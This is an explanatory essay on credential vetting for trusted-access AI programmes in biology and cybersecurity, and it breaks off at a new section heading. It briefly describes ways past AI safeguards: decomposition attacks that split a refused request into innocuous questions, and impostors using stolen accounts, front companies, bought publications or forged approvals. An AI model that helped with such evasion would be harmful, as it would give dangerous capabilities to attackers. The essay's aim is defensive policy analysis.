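# Checking the Credentials of Biology and Cybersecurity Users of AI

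## What a credential has to show about an AI user

Large AI models can help a scientist design a vaccine or a programmer find a security hole, and much of the same knowledge would help someone build a pathogen or break into a network. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore block some biology and cybersecurity requests from the general public. They unlock part of what they block for people they have vetted, such as virologists and the testers whom firms hire to check their security by attacking their systems. The vetting relies on records that each profession already keeps for other purposes, such as a university post, a professional certificate or a public list of bugs found. Whether the programmes work depends on how well those records separate defenders from attackers, which probably differs between biology and cybersecurity.

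Something is dual-use if it can be used for both protection and harm, such as an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a security flaw) or a method for studying a virus. A trusted tier is a level of access at which a company relaxes some safeguards for users it has vetted. OpenAI, for example, built GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, for customers it has authenticated as defenders. Some limits usually remain. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology requests a model should refuse, recommends keeping limits on the most dangerous pathogens even for verified researchers.

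### Why companies judge the user as well as the text

Legitimate and malicious users can send an AI the same request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a cybersecurity example, "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer who wants to fix the vulnerabilities would type this, but an intruder with someone else's code would type the same words.

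A filter that checks only the text has to treat both people alike. It can refuse and leave the vaccine designer without help, or answer and allow what Wybitul describes as a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a request that any filter would refuse into a series of ordinary-looking questions and combines the answers. Checking the rest of the conversation for context helps little, because the user wrote that too, and anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory.

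In biology, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) point out in *Know Your Scientist* that software cannot yet reliably predict from a new protein sequence whether the protein would be toxic or help a pathogen. Comparing the sequence with known pathogens catches only known pathogens, so it misses new designs. Since nobody can settle whether the output is dangerous, they propose asking whether to trust the person requesting it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) takes a similar position on cybersecurity. It argues that broad limits on dual-use capabilities penalise white-hat hackers, who make everyone's software safer by looking for flaws in order to get them fixed. It therefore recommends that developers block dual-use requests from most users but allow them from researchers they have authenticated.

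Wybitul argues that legitimate users lose nothing if a company demands verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, since they can still choose to accept the refusal. That seems right for users, but the argument is weaker on safety, because every impostor who passes the check gets an answer that a blanket refusal would have denied them. The case for trusted tiers therefore depends on how good the check is, and Wybitul grants that it has to be strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries.

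### An idea from banks and gene synthesis

Most of the checks are borrowed from other industries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, draws explicitly on two. The first is banking, where "know your customer" rules exist to keep out money launderers and terrorists. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, which in practice means looking at a government document and searching lists of known or suspected terrorists. For riskier customers, the bank may also ask who ultimately owns a company or search the press for signs of crime. The second industry is gene synthesis, where US guidance recommends that firms making DNA to order verify that a customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community".

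Shah and colleagues suggest that AI developers could likewise ask for identity documents and search the same lists. They would also review the applicant's past queries, as a bank reviews past transactions. Feldman and colleagues go further in biology and want the applicant's own institution to vouch for the applicant, and to risk losing its access if it vouches badly.

The criteria carried over are a reasonable belief about who the applicant is and membership of the scientific community, which concerns where the applicant works and with whom. Neither directly shows what the applicant will do with the answer, which is what an AI company wants to know.

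### Identity, affiliation, competence and purpose

A credential signal is any checkable fact about an applicant that a company takes as evidence of legitimate use. Such facts can bear on four separate questions:

- who the applicant is
- whether they belong to the organisation they name
- whether they are competent in the field
- whether they mean well

The requirements in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's scheme for security workers, fit under these headings. The identity check uses a government photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie, to prove that the applicant is the person named, but it does not show their purpose. A legal name, address and business registration number tie the application to an organisation. For access to offensive work, a team can show skill through members' certificates in offensive security, and a firm can show it through public credit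 for finding a flaw. To show purpose, the applicant describes the work and, for some kinds of team, confirms that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. That confirmation is an attestation, a signed statement that the company accepts largely on trust.

The checks proposed for biology reveal slightly more about a user's purpose. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, sets out checks that become stricter as the risk of the tool rises. Checks for lower-risk tools include an institutional email address. Riskier tools require a video call or an identity document, along with publications or conference appearances that link the person to the scientific community. For the riskiest tools, the paper suggests grant documents, evidence that the institution supports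 or oversees the project, or a call to a colleague who knows the plans. The call comes closest to establishing purpose because someone other than the applicant answers, but it confirms only that a legitimate project exists. A person with a real grant could still plan to misuse the tool, and Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control fully solves the problem of malicious insiders.

Some evidence does bear directly on intent, such as a conviction under a biological weapons statute. Feldman and colleagues would exclude anyone with such a conviction and everyone on government sanctions lists, but those lists cover only people whom a government has already identified. A user's behaviour after admission can also be evidence. In their example, a user who generates sequences resembling viral proteins has an obvious explanation if they declared work on influenza vaccines, but would need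 to explain why if they declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes. This evidence is useful, but it comes from monitoring users after the company has let them in.

Most credentials are evidence of identity, affiliation and competence, and reviewers have to infer purpose. Competence differs from the other two because it also makes an attacker more dangerous. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that these decisions ultimately rest on good-faith judgement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) counts the validation of know-your-customer information among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which are open-ended and can't be settled by a purely technical fix.

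### Two kinds of error, and a ratio

When a company checks credentials, it can admit a malicious applicant (a false acceptance), or it can refuse a legitimate applicant or give them too little access (a false rejection). Carter and Butchello warn that false rejections are more common for newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South, because measures of legitimacy favour established, well-funded ones.

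One number captures how well a check separates the two groups. The likelihood ratio is how often malicious applicants pass divided by how often honest ones do, and lower is better. At 0 no attacker gets in. At 1 the check is worthless, because the people admitted contain the same proportion of attackers as the people who applied. In general:

odds that an admitted user is malicious = odds that an applicant is malicious × likelihood ratio

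Strictness alone does not improve the ratio. If a check admits only a tenth of the attackers but also only a tenth of the honest applicants, the ratio is 1.

A credential brings the ratio down only if it is harder for an impostor to produce than for an honest applicant. That difference matters more than how hard the credential is to get overall. Anyone can type a profession into a text box, so doing that separates nobody. A university post is better because a working biologist already has one and can prove it in a few minutes, while an outsider would have to get hired, forge the link or steal someone's account. However, an insider with bad intentions can prove it as easily as an honest colleague. A hard exam in breaking into computers is less clearly useful, because it takes an honest student months of study, while an attacker who already has the skills may find it rather easy.

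The burden on an attacker can also come later, as punishment. Shah and colleagues recall that bank customers once split up their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, until lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. Identity checks on AI users work similarly. Wybitul estimates that they cost under $2 a user and sees their main value in deterrence and in the trail they leave for investigators. Having to put a real name on the account burdens attackers much more than defenders, provided the attackers use their own names.

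Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran a large field test of the banks' own checks. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), they set up 12 shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide their owners. Some came from places that should worry a compliance officer, such as Pakistan for terrorism financing or Papua New Guinea for corruption, and others came from Australia and New Zealand for comparison. The researchers then approached 5,000 banks, plus 7,000 firms that set up such companies and arrange accounts for them. Signs of terrorism financing led to more refusals and more unanswered requests, but otherwise the risk profile made almost no difference. About a third of the replies that asked for further documents did not specify that these had to identify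 the company's real owner. In a later summary, *Banking bad*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers.

That is a likelihood ratio not far from 1. The comparison is loose because every company in the test belonged to the researchers, who measured how banks respond to warning signs, not how often real launderers get accounts. Still, the result reflects poorly on the banking industry, whose rules AI developers are copying.

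### A worked example with invented numbers

The formula combines the likelihood ratio with the share of attackers among applicants, and that share can easily matter more. All figures in the table below are invented, on the assumption that would-be attackers are much rarer among applicants in biology than in cybersecurity and that biology's checks are somewhat better.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
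|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious applicants | 1 | 100 |
| Honest applicants who pass | 95% | 80% |
| Malicious applicants who pass | 30% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Honest applicants refused | 500 | 1,980 |
| Malicious applicants admitted, on average | 0.3 | 50 |
| Malicious share of admitted users | about 1 in 31,700 | about 1 in 159 |

An admitted user in cybersecurity is about 200 times as likely to be malicious as one in biology. Cybersecurity's weaker check accounts for a factor of only 2, because malicious applicants are 0.63 times as likely to pass it as honest ones, compared with 0.32 times in biology. The remaining factor of about 100 comes from the larger share of malicious applicants in cybersecurity. With biology's check, cybersecurity would improve from 1 malicious user in 159 to about 1 in 315. With cybersecurity's check, biology would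 worsen from 1 in 31,700 to about 1 in 16,000, still far below cybersecurity's rate. To match biology's current rate while still passing 80% of honest applicants, cybersecurity's check could let through only 1 in 400 attackers, instead of the half it lets through now.

The check contributes little to biology's reassuring figure, and it turns away 500 honest scientists for a 70% chance of stopping one attacker. The US National Research Council found the same problem when it studied lie detectors for screening government employees. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) reported that when the guilty are a tiny fraction of those tested, a test sensitive enough to spot most of them also flags large numbers of innocent people.

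The potential harm also differs between the two fields, since one admitted attacker with a pandemic pathogen could do far more damage than one with a working exploit. If a company judged a biological attacker to be 200 times as harmful as a cyber attacker, the two hypothetical programmes would be equally risky per admitted user.

The share of attackers among applicants can also change with how carefully a company checks. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), a game-theory paper about people who pass themselves off as members of another group, models the amount of imposture and the effort put into checking as depending on each other. In the model, moderately accurate detection can keep imposture quite low even when the stakes are very high. A company known for careful checking might therefore get fewer applications from attackers, which could help more than a modest gain in the ratio.

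For that to work, failing the check has to have a real consequence. Anthropic lets an applicant it has turned down reapply to its cybersecurity programme after seven days, which is reasonable for honest people who sent the wrong document but also gives impostors an easy second try. Suppose everyone refused in the invented cybersecurity case tries once more, with the same chances as before. Honest refusals fall from 1,980 to 396, but 75 attackers get in instead of 50. The likelihood ratio worsens from 0.63 to 0.78, and 1 admitted user in 128 is malicious. Companies do not claim that the check is enough on its own. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that its identity and use-case questions are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that the company relies on its other safeguards to work alongside them.

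## What employers, biosafety committees and publications show about a biologist

Research biologists in the United States do not need a licence, and they have no professional register like those in Italy and Brazil. A company that wants to vet an American virologist has to rely on records that other organisations made for their own purposes. These include university employment records and email addresses, biosafety committee approvals of the laboratory's experiments, grants and journal articles. The FBI has also run background checks on the small group of biologists who handle the most dangerous pathogens.

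Most of these records depend on an employer. A biologist who leaves a university keeps the publications but usually loses the email address, the committee's approval and the use of the grant. An AI company mainly learns from these records that a real institution has taken the person on. How useful that is depends on how closely the institution checks its own staff.

### A job and an email address

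An institutional email address is the easiest record to check. The institution's IT department issues it to people on its staff or student list. A company confirms it by sending a code to the address, which proves the applicant can read mail there. Some scientific services require little more. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, asks for an institutional address and agreement to its terms of use, as Carter and Butchello note in their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

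Universities give email addresses to undergraduates, administrators and historians as well as biologists, and some let graduates keep theirs for life. Many belong to shared login systems that let a website check whether a person is staff, a student or an alumnus, but not whether they have ever worked with a virus. To establish that, a reviewer has to find the applicant on a laboratory's web page and check that the email address listed there is the one that received the verification code. The page proves little without this check, because an impostor can pick a name from it.

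The easiest way for an outsider to gain access is probably to steal or buy the password to a real account. Setting up a company with its own website and email takes more work, but nobody at a real institution will notice the intrusion. Carter and Butchello suggest that a reviewer who does not recognise an institution look at its website or other public sources. A website alone is weak evidence, because anyone can build one in an afternoon.

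The check leaves out independent scientists, founders of very new firms, and people who use free email accounts for work because their institutions' email is unreliable.

### What a biosafety committee approves

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews an institution's work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, which includes most genetic engineering. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, requires these committees under its NIH Guidelines. If an institution receives NIH money for any such research, it must follow the guidelines for all such research there, whoever funds it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains.

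An IBC approves projects, and it assesses the people involved to judge whether they will work safely. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft replacement for the Guidelines, describes a committee of at least five members, two of whom have no other tie to the institution. The committee decides how strictly the laboratory must contain the organism, then assesses the facilities, the procedures and the "training, and expertise of personnel involved in the research". It might ask whether a new postdoctoral researcher knows how to handle an infected mouse, but it has no particular reason to ask what that researcher would do with a more dangerous virus.

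Outsiders can now confirm much of this. Institutions must post the minutes of every IBC meeting held since 1 June 2025, and NIH publishes the members' names for all active committees, according to *Biosafety* (2025), a University of Maine notice to its researchers. The lists also give contact details for the committee's chair and the institution's biosafety officer, according to the CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. An AI company could therefore call the biosafety officer and ask whether an applicant's project exists.

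An AI company would need to call the biosafety officer, on the number in NIH's list, to confirm an approval from an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Public access to the committee's minutes also helps impostors, because someone posing as a virologist can read them, choose a suitable approved project and describe it accurately. The impostor could then forge the approval with little more than a letterhead, but would find it much harder to get the officer to confirm it.

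The larger gap is in computational work. The current Guidelines apply to genetic material, so they don't cover a protein that exists only as a sequence on a computer. NIH's draft explicitly covers research "in laboratory settings". A scientist who designs proteins with AI and sends the sequences to a collaborator for testing may have no approval to show, even at a university with a conscientious committee. This is a problem for AI companies because people who work mainly at a computer are likely to be among the keenest users of their models. An IBC record is most useful when the applicant wants help with an experiment already under way, because a reviewer can compare the request with the approved project.

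Privately funded research is also mostly outside the system, apart from work with the listed pathogens discussed below. In May 2025 an executive order told the White House science office to develop a strategy for governing research that receives no federal money, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. For now, a legitimate start-up funded by venture capital can have no IBC.

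### New US rules in 2026

NIH's draft, published on 19 August 2026, would extend biosafety committees' oversight beyond engineered genetic material to naturally occurring human pathogens, toxins and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. More biologists would then have an approval to show. For example, a microbiologist who studies an unmodified strain of a dangerous bacterium may not have one today.

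Other parts of the draft would make an approval harder to interpret. The current rules forbid delegated review, but a table in NIH (2026) comparing them with the draft lists several kinds of lower-risk research that one member or a small group could approve for the whole committee. "Approved by the IBC" might then mean that only one member had approved the work. Delegating the review of routine work seems sensible for safety, but an AI company shouldn't treat one member's approval as the judgement of five people.

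Institutions would also stop sending NIH a list of members every year. Instead, a senior official would sign an assurance that the institution follows the policy. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last up to four years. The institution would keep the list of members on its own website. This would make it harder for outsiders to check a committee, because a front organisation can invent one on its own website but cannot add itself to NIH's list. NIH could fix this by publishing the names of institutions whose assurances it has approved.

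Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the draft would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. The current Guidelines should therefore apply until at least April 2027.

A separate policy has increased the penalties for lying to the government about risky experiments. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, with serious consequences for society. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project meets the definition. Institutions whose work might come close to meeting it must appoint an official who certifies their applications, under penalty of law. A central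 review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and failing to recognise and report such research can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

These are attestations, like the ones AI companies collect, but the people who sign them have more to lose. An AI company might learn more from a copy of the federal statement than from a new promise on its own form. The statement would not help with everyone, because the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves an "entity of concern", a category for certain foreign countries, institutions and individuals. The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own instructions, so few researchers have much experience with the policy yet.

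### The FBI's check on individuals

American biology has no individual licence, with a partial exception for people who have access to select agents. These are pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, that the US government lists because they could pose a severe threat to health or agriculture. Federal law requires laboratories that hold them, and the people with access to them, to register with the Federal Select Agent Program. Each person must also pass an FBI security risk assessment.

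The applicant supplies fingerprints and personal details, and the FBI searches government databases for facts that disqualify a person by law. These include a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and suspected involvement in terrorism. Clearance lasts at most three years.

This is the only record discussed here that involves a search for signs that a person is dangerous. But the search finds only what a government has already recorded, so an employee with a clean history passes. It is only a partial exception to the rule about institutions, because a registered laboratory must nominate the person and still decides who gets access to the freezer.

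Most impostors could not get a false clearance, because they would have to deceive the FBI about their fingerprints. But they could easily write a letter that mentions a clearance, and an AI company has no easy way to check whether it is real. US law shields details of the registrations from public-records requests, so the company would have to ask the laboratory's responsible official, who answers to the government for compliance and might well refuse to discuss it.

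The check also covers few people. In 2022 the programme's register included 187 organisations with laboratories at biosafety level 3 and 8 with laboratories at level 4, the two strictest levels of containment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of those are hospital or public-health laboratories that do no research. Requiring every biologist who wants AI help to have the clearance would exclude nearly all of them, including most people who design vaccines. The clearance makes more sense as a condition for detailed help with the listed agents.

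### ORCID, papers and grants

ORCID is a non-profit that gives researchers a free 16-digit identifier, which distinguishes them in databases from others with the same name. Anyone with an email address can register in a few minutes, and ORCID does not check who they are. The owner can add jobs, degrees and papers to the record. Universities, publishers and funders that belong to ORCID can add entries too, and each entry shows its source.

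An ORCID number alone is worthless as a credential. An employment entry is about as good evidence as a university email address if a university added it, but no better than any other claim on a form if the applicant typed it. The numbers are also public, so a company should make the applicant log in to ORCID rather than copy out the digits. Carter and Butchello list ORCID among the ways to show that someone belongs to the scientific community, but it can show this only if the reviewer checks who added each entry.

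Published papers show what the applicant has worked on and with whom. Journal editors and peer reviewers have judged whether the methods and results look sound, and a reviewer at an AI company can find the papers within minutes in PubMed, a free index of biomedical literature. But papers don't show that the applicant is the author, unless the email address on a paper matches the one on the application.

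Paper mills have made a publication record easier to buy. These businesses produce fabricated or low-quality papers and sell authorship. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles about every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific articles doubles about every 15 years. AI has also made plausible text very easy to produce. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak and colleagues, 2025) tracked words that became suddenly common after ChatGPT appeared, and concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

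The two figures measure different things. Most researchers counted in the second estimate may only have been polishing their English, which doesn't make them impostors or their research false. The paper-mill figure is more worrying, but the typical customer is a doctor or academic with a real job who needs publications for promotion. That person has cheated an employer but is very probably not planning an attack. Mills have mainly made papers less reliable as evidence of competence. Their effect on security is narrower, in that an attacker who plans ahead can now buy a short publication record.

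A long publication record is harder to buy. Buying ten years of papers, with co-authors at several institutions who have careers of their own, would be a large purchase and easy to notice. But requiring such a record excludes doctoral students, technicians and industry scientists, who may publish little or nothing. A company that wants to include them has to accept shorter publication records, which are also the easiest to fake.

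Grants come with better scrutiny, because expert reviewers have read the research plan and the funder has paid the institution rather than the individual. NIH's public database, RePORTER, lists the lead researcher, institution and project, so a company can check a grant without relying on a document from the applicant. An impostor would struggle to add a false grant to the database but could easily claim someone else's real one. Like IBC minutes, the database is evidence that a project exists, but it doesn't show who the applicant is. It also omits most industry work and rarely names junior scientists.

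### Why more records may not mean more security

Asking for several of these records multiplies the protection only if the checks are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an email check and a publication check each pass 95% of honest applicants and 30% of impostors. If the two were independent, about 90% of honest applicants and 9% of impostors would pass both. The likelihood ratio, which is the impostors' pass rate divided by the honest applicants' pass rate, would fall from 0.32 for one check to 0.10 for both.

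But the checks are not independent. An impostor who has taken over a professor's email account can also claim the professor's papers and grants, and probably reset the ORCID password. If every impostor who passes the first check also passes the second, 30% still get in while more honest applicants drop out. The ratio is then 0.33, slightly worse than with one check.

An extra record helps when an impostor would need a different skill or accomplice to produce it. The company could compare the user's face on a video call with a photo on the laboratory's website, or call a colleague or biosafety officer at a number it found itself. Either check would catch many people using a stolen password, but neither would catch a real professor who intends to do harm.

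### What a verified biologist should receive

Because the records are imperfect, it matters what a company unlocks for someone who passes. *BioTIER*, the benchmark for refusals in biology, has 542 test questions in three groups, all written by experts with doctorates in fields such as virology and biosecurity. It recommends that a model answer 144 of the questions for anybody, including some that sound alarming but ask only for harmless or widely known facts. Another 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses or measuring how much virus a sample contains. *BioTIER* recommends that a model refuse these for the public and answer them for verified researchers.

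The remaining 249 cover a very narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or evade the screening of DNA orders. Ordinary verification is not enough for these. *BioTIER* makes an exception only for biosecurity specialists who have gone through much deeper vetting and need to test what a model can still do after its developer has added safeguards.

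This seems the right response to weak credentials, because it limits the harm from wrongly accepting someone. Someone with a stolen university account would still get help with virus engineering, but not with the steps in the most dangerous group. Honest researchers lose little if, as *BioTIER* argues, those topics make up only a tiny fraction of biology. The benchmark also marks questions about select agents separately. A company could in principle reserve those answers for people with the FBI's clearance, if laboratories were willing to confirm it.

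### Matching the check to the tool

The NTI framework, published in January 2026, applies a similar idea to specialised biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins or predict how a mutation changes a virus. Carter and Butchello ask first how dangerous the tool is and then how much of it the user wants. A user who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. A user who reaches it through an API, a connection to a copy that the developer keeps and can monitor, can do neither. The framework has four risk levels, and at all but the lowest, online access calls for a lighter check than a download:

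- **Very low risk**, such as a model that predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules. Anyone may download it or use it online.
- **Low risk**, such as a general model trained on many kinds of protein or genome that nobody has validated by experiment. Anyone may use it online. To download it, a user needs a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in such tools.
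- **Medium risk**, such as a model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it escapes existing immunity. Online users need the affiliation. To download it, they must also prove their identity by call or official document, show a link to the scientific community and complete a training module on misuse if one exists.
- **High risk**, such as a model that developers trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experimental data. Online users face the identity and community checks. To download it, they must also document a specific project, for instance through a grant, the institution's support or a colleague who knows the plans.

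The framework uses most of the records described above, and asks for the harder ones only where they are worth the trouble. Its weakness is online access to the most dangerous tools, because a person with a passport and a few publications could use one without anyone confirming their project. Carter and Butchello rely on monitoring to make up for this, and suggest that even a simple count of a user's queries can reveal unusual use. They also acknowledge that many of the more advanced oversight methods are underdeveloped. DNA synthesis companies are often stricter with their riskiest orders and ask for signed approval from a biosafety officer.

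The framework is based on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop in September 2025. These methods are a reasonable way to find out what scientists would tolerate, but they do not measure how many impostors the checks would stop.

### Letting institutions vouch

Carter and Butchello leave the checking to whoever provides the tool. *Know Your Scientist*, published a month later by Feldman and colleagues, gives much of it to the applicant's employer. A researcher would apply through their institution, which would confirm who they are, what their role is and that the planned use is legitimate. The provider would keep a list of institutions whose confirmation it accepts. It might consider whether an institution has an institutional biosafety committee, receives federal research money and has followed the rules in the past, and it would require more for tools that can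 design whole genomes than for small protein models.

The provider then monitors what the researcher does. Software compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a match doesn't fit the declared project, the provider can freeze the output until a person has reviewed it. A separate system looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated alerts or access at unexpected times. Feldman and colleagues want a person to decide before anyone loses access. Providers would also share a list of people and institutions they have expelled, so that a user expelled by one company could not join another.

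The proposal has an advantage over a remote check of documents. A head of department may know things that public records would not show, such as that an applicant has stopped coming to the laboratory or has no project that needs the tool. The institution also has a reason to pay attention, because it could lose access for everyone.

Feldman and colleagues compare their scheme to the select agent programme, in which the government sets the rules and excludes certain people while laboratories control daily access. The comparison makes the scheme look somewhat stronger than it is, because in the select agent programme the FBI checks every individual and breaking the rules can be a crime, neither of which is true of a voluntary scheme. The paper also discusses federal vetting of individuals for the riskiest models, but calls this probably the hardest option to put into practice.

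It also argues that providers can start immediately, because universities already vet researchers through hiring, training and biosafety review. That is too optimistic for computational biology, where the biosafety committee has often never seen the work and a personnel office cannot judge whether a request to design viral proteins makes sense. Someone at the university would have to take on the new job of judging such requests. An institution that could lose access because of one bad decision might also refuse anyone unusual to protect itself.

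The paper concedes that a state with enough money could set up a front institution, and says the scheme would probably work mainly against lone actors, which seems fair. The scheme would not restrict models that anyone can download, and Feldman and colleagues conclude that developers should not release such tools openly.

### Cost, poorer countries and scientists without an institution

Many of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought simple registration would not be a great burden for users. But checking people takes staff, and Carter and Butchello warn that institutions with little money or high staff turnover could struggle to maintain it. They add that the medium- and high-risk checks need continuing support. To share the work, they propose that funders pay for computing and that common platforms host many tools and verify users once. They accept that such platforms would be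 expensive.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, praises the framework but objects that it overlooks the effect on scientists' careers. Promotion committees took years to recognise openly released software as an achievement, and most still would not give similar credit for a tool behind an access check. A young scientist who follows the framework would thus take on a long-term hosting bill and get less credit for the tool. Carter and Butchello do discuss the pressure for openness from journals and funders, and free hosting would remove part of the bill. But free hosting would not change what promotion committees reward, which may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

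Feldman and colleagues consider the added burden small because researchers already need approval for grants and laboratory work, which is plausible for a large American university. But the provider saves effort mainly by moving the work to someone else.

Scientists in poorer countries face a different problem, because a reviewer in California may never have heard of their institution. Carter and Butchello would let reviewers accept a reasonable explanation where the usual evidence is missing, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. They also argue that online access can help poorer laboratories, since a hosted tool requires less expertise and no powerful computers. Hosted tools address cost well, but accepting explanations involves a trade-off, because an impostor can offer a reasonable one too. A call to a colleague or biosafety officer would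 often be better evidence of legitimacy when the institution is unfamiliar.

Flexibility would not help people who distrust whoever holds their data. Interviewees warned that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers fear funding cuts or intimidation if they reveal what they study.

*Know Your Scientist* does not address poorer countries. Two of the signs of trustworthiness it suggests, an institutional biosafety committee and federally funded research, come from the American system, and a good laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka could easily lack both. It might find a sponsor, because Feldman and colleagues would let a trusted institution apply on behalf of outside collaborators and independent researchers. The sponsor would vet the person and the project, oversee the work and share the blame for misuse.

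The main concession Feldman and colleagues make to independent scientists is sponsorship. Otherwise, they see little reason for people who have no institution and take no part in cutting-edge research to have unsupervised access to tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. Their argument is persuasive for those tools but weaker for general chatbots, which the paper distinguishes because a large part of the public has legitimate uses for them. For example, a retired microbiologist who writes about vaccines may want ordinary technical answers that a cautious filter blocks.

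They also suggest that a provider treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. This could be unfair to the people with the fewest contacts. A university may refuse because it distrusts the applicant, or because nobody there knows them or wants to do the paperwork. Unless the university gives its reason, the provider cannot tell why it refused.

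## Biology access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both vet biologists mainly through their employers. At OpenAI, an organisation applies for access, signs a contract and takes responsibility for its staff, which resembles the vouching that Feldman and colleagues propose. Anthropic blocked almost all biology on its strongest public model in the summer of 2026, then began inviting a few scientists to use a less restricted version. Many working biologists therefore have no obvious way into either company's programme, and some have complained at length.

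### OpenAI's three routes

The first route was OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already had a service agreement with the company. Institutions requested an application from their account representative. OpenAI then reviewed their intended use and their biosafety and security controls, among other factors. Admitted institutions got more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still blocked anything associated with weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

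A broader programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, covers OpenAI's mainline models. An organisation can apply without an existing account, because OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form accepts "N/A" in place of an account number. Approved uses include vaccine and drug development, public-health work, bioinformatics, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means investors' checks on biotech companies. An organisation may use the programme only for the activities described in its approved application.

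OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life-science research, to eligible institutions as a research preview. According to OpenAI's *Request access* form, an applicant's research should have a clear public benefit. The applicant's organisation should give access only to people with an approved need, remove it promptly when the need ends, and protect its accounts against takeover. After sending the form, the applicant goes through a government ID check and supplies basic business details. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related scheme for vetted developers and government partners who build defences against biological threats.

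### What OpenAI checks and what it takes on trust

For Trusted Access for Biology Research, OpenAI asks applicants to establish four things:

- who they are
- that they belong to the organisation they name
- that they have authority to apply on its behalf
- that their research purpose fits the institution's mission

OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards. Its listed requirements do not include approval by an institutional biosafety committee, though it could request proof of that as an extra document. Leaving this approval off the list seems sensible for mainline models, since much of the work people bring to them happens on a computer and no committee has reviewed it.

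The test of purpose is fairly weak. It would flag an advertising agency that asked for help with viruses, but a virology institute's mission covers nearly any question about them, so the test would miss a virologist there who intended harm.

OpenAI takes the organisation's word on its internal controls. By signing, the organisation warrants that it has:

- policies on misconduct and ways to report it, such as an anonymous channel
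- basic controls against malicious insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who is responsible for insider threats and oversees use of the programme

It also promises to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, unauthorised access or a breach of the terms.

False information on the form is a material breach of the contract, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. The organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, though government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this. Feldman and colleagues want an institution that vouches badly to lose its access. OpenAI's terms go further, because the institution could also lose money.

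An established university has far more to lose under such a contract than a front company set up to obtain access, which risks almost nothing and will not report its own misuse within 24 hours or at all. So the terms mainly protect against a dishonest employee of an honest institution, a real threat that identity checks miss completely.

The attestations could even make the vetting worse at screening out dishonest institutions. Suppose that only 80% of honest laboratories can truthfully say they have a named person responsible for insider threats, because small ones have never needed one, while every front company claims to have one. On these invented figures, a front company is 1.25 times as likely as an honest laboratory to meet that requirement (a likelihood ratio of 1.25), so the admitted group would contain a higher proportion of impostors than the applicants did. OpenAI has to rely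 on the identity check, its research into the organisation and its monitoring to compensate.

### Why Anthropic blocked biology for almost everyone

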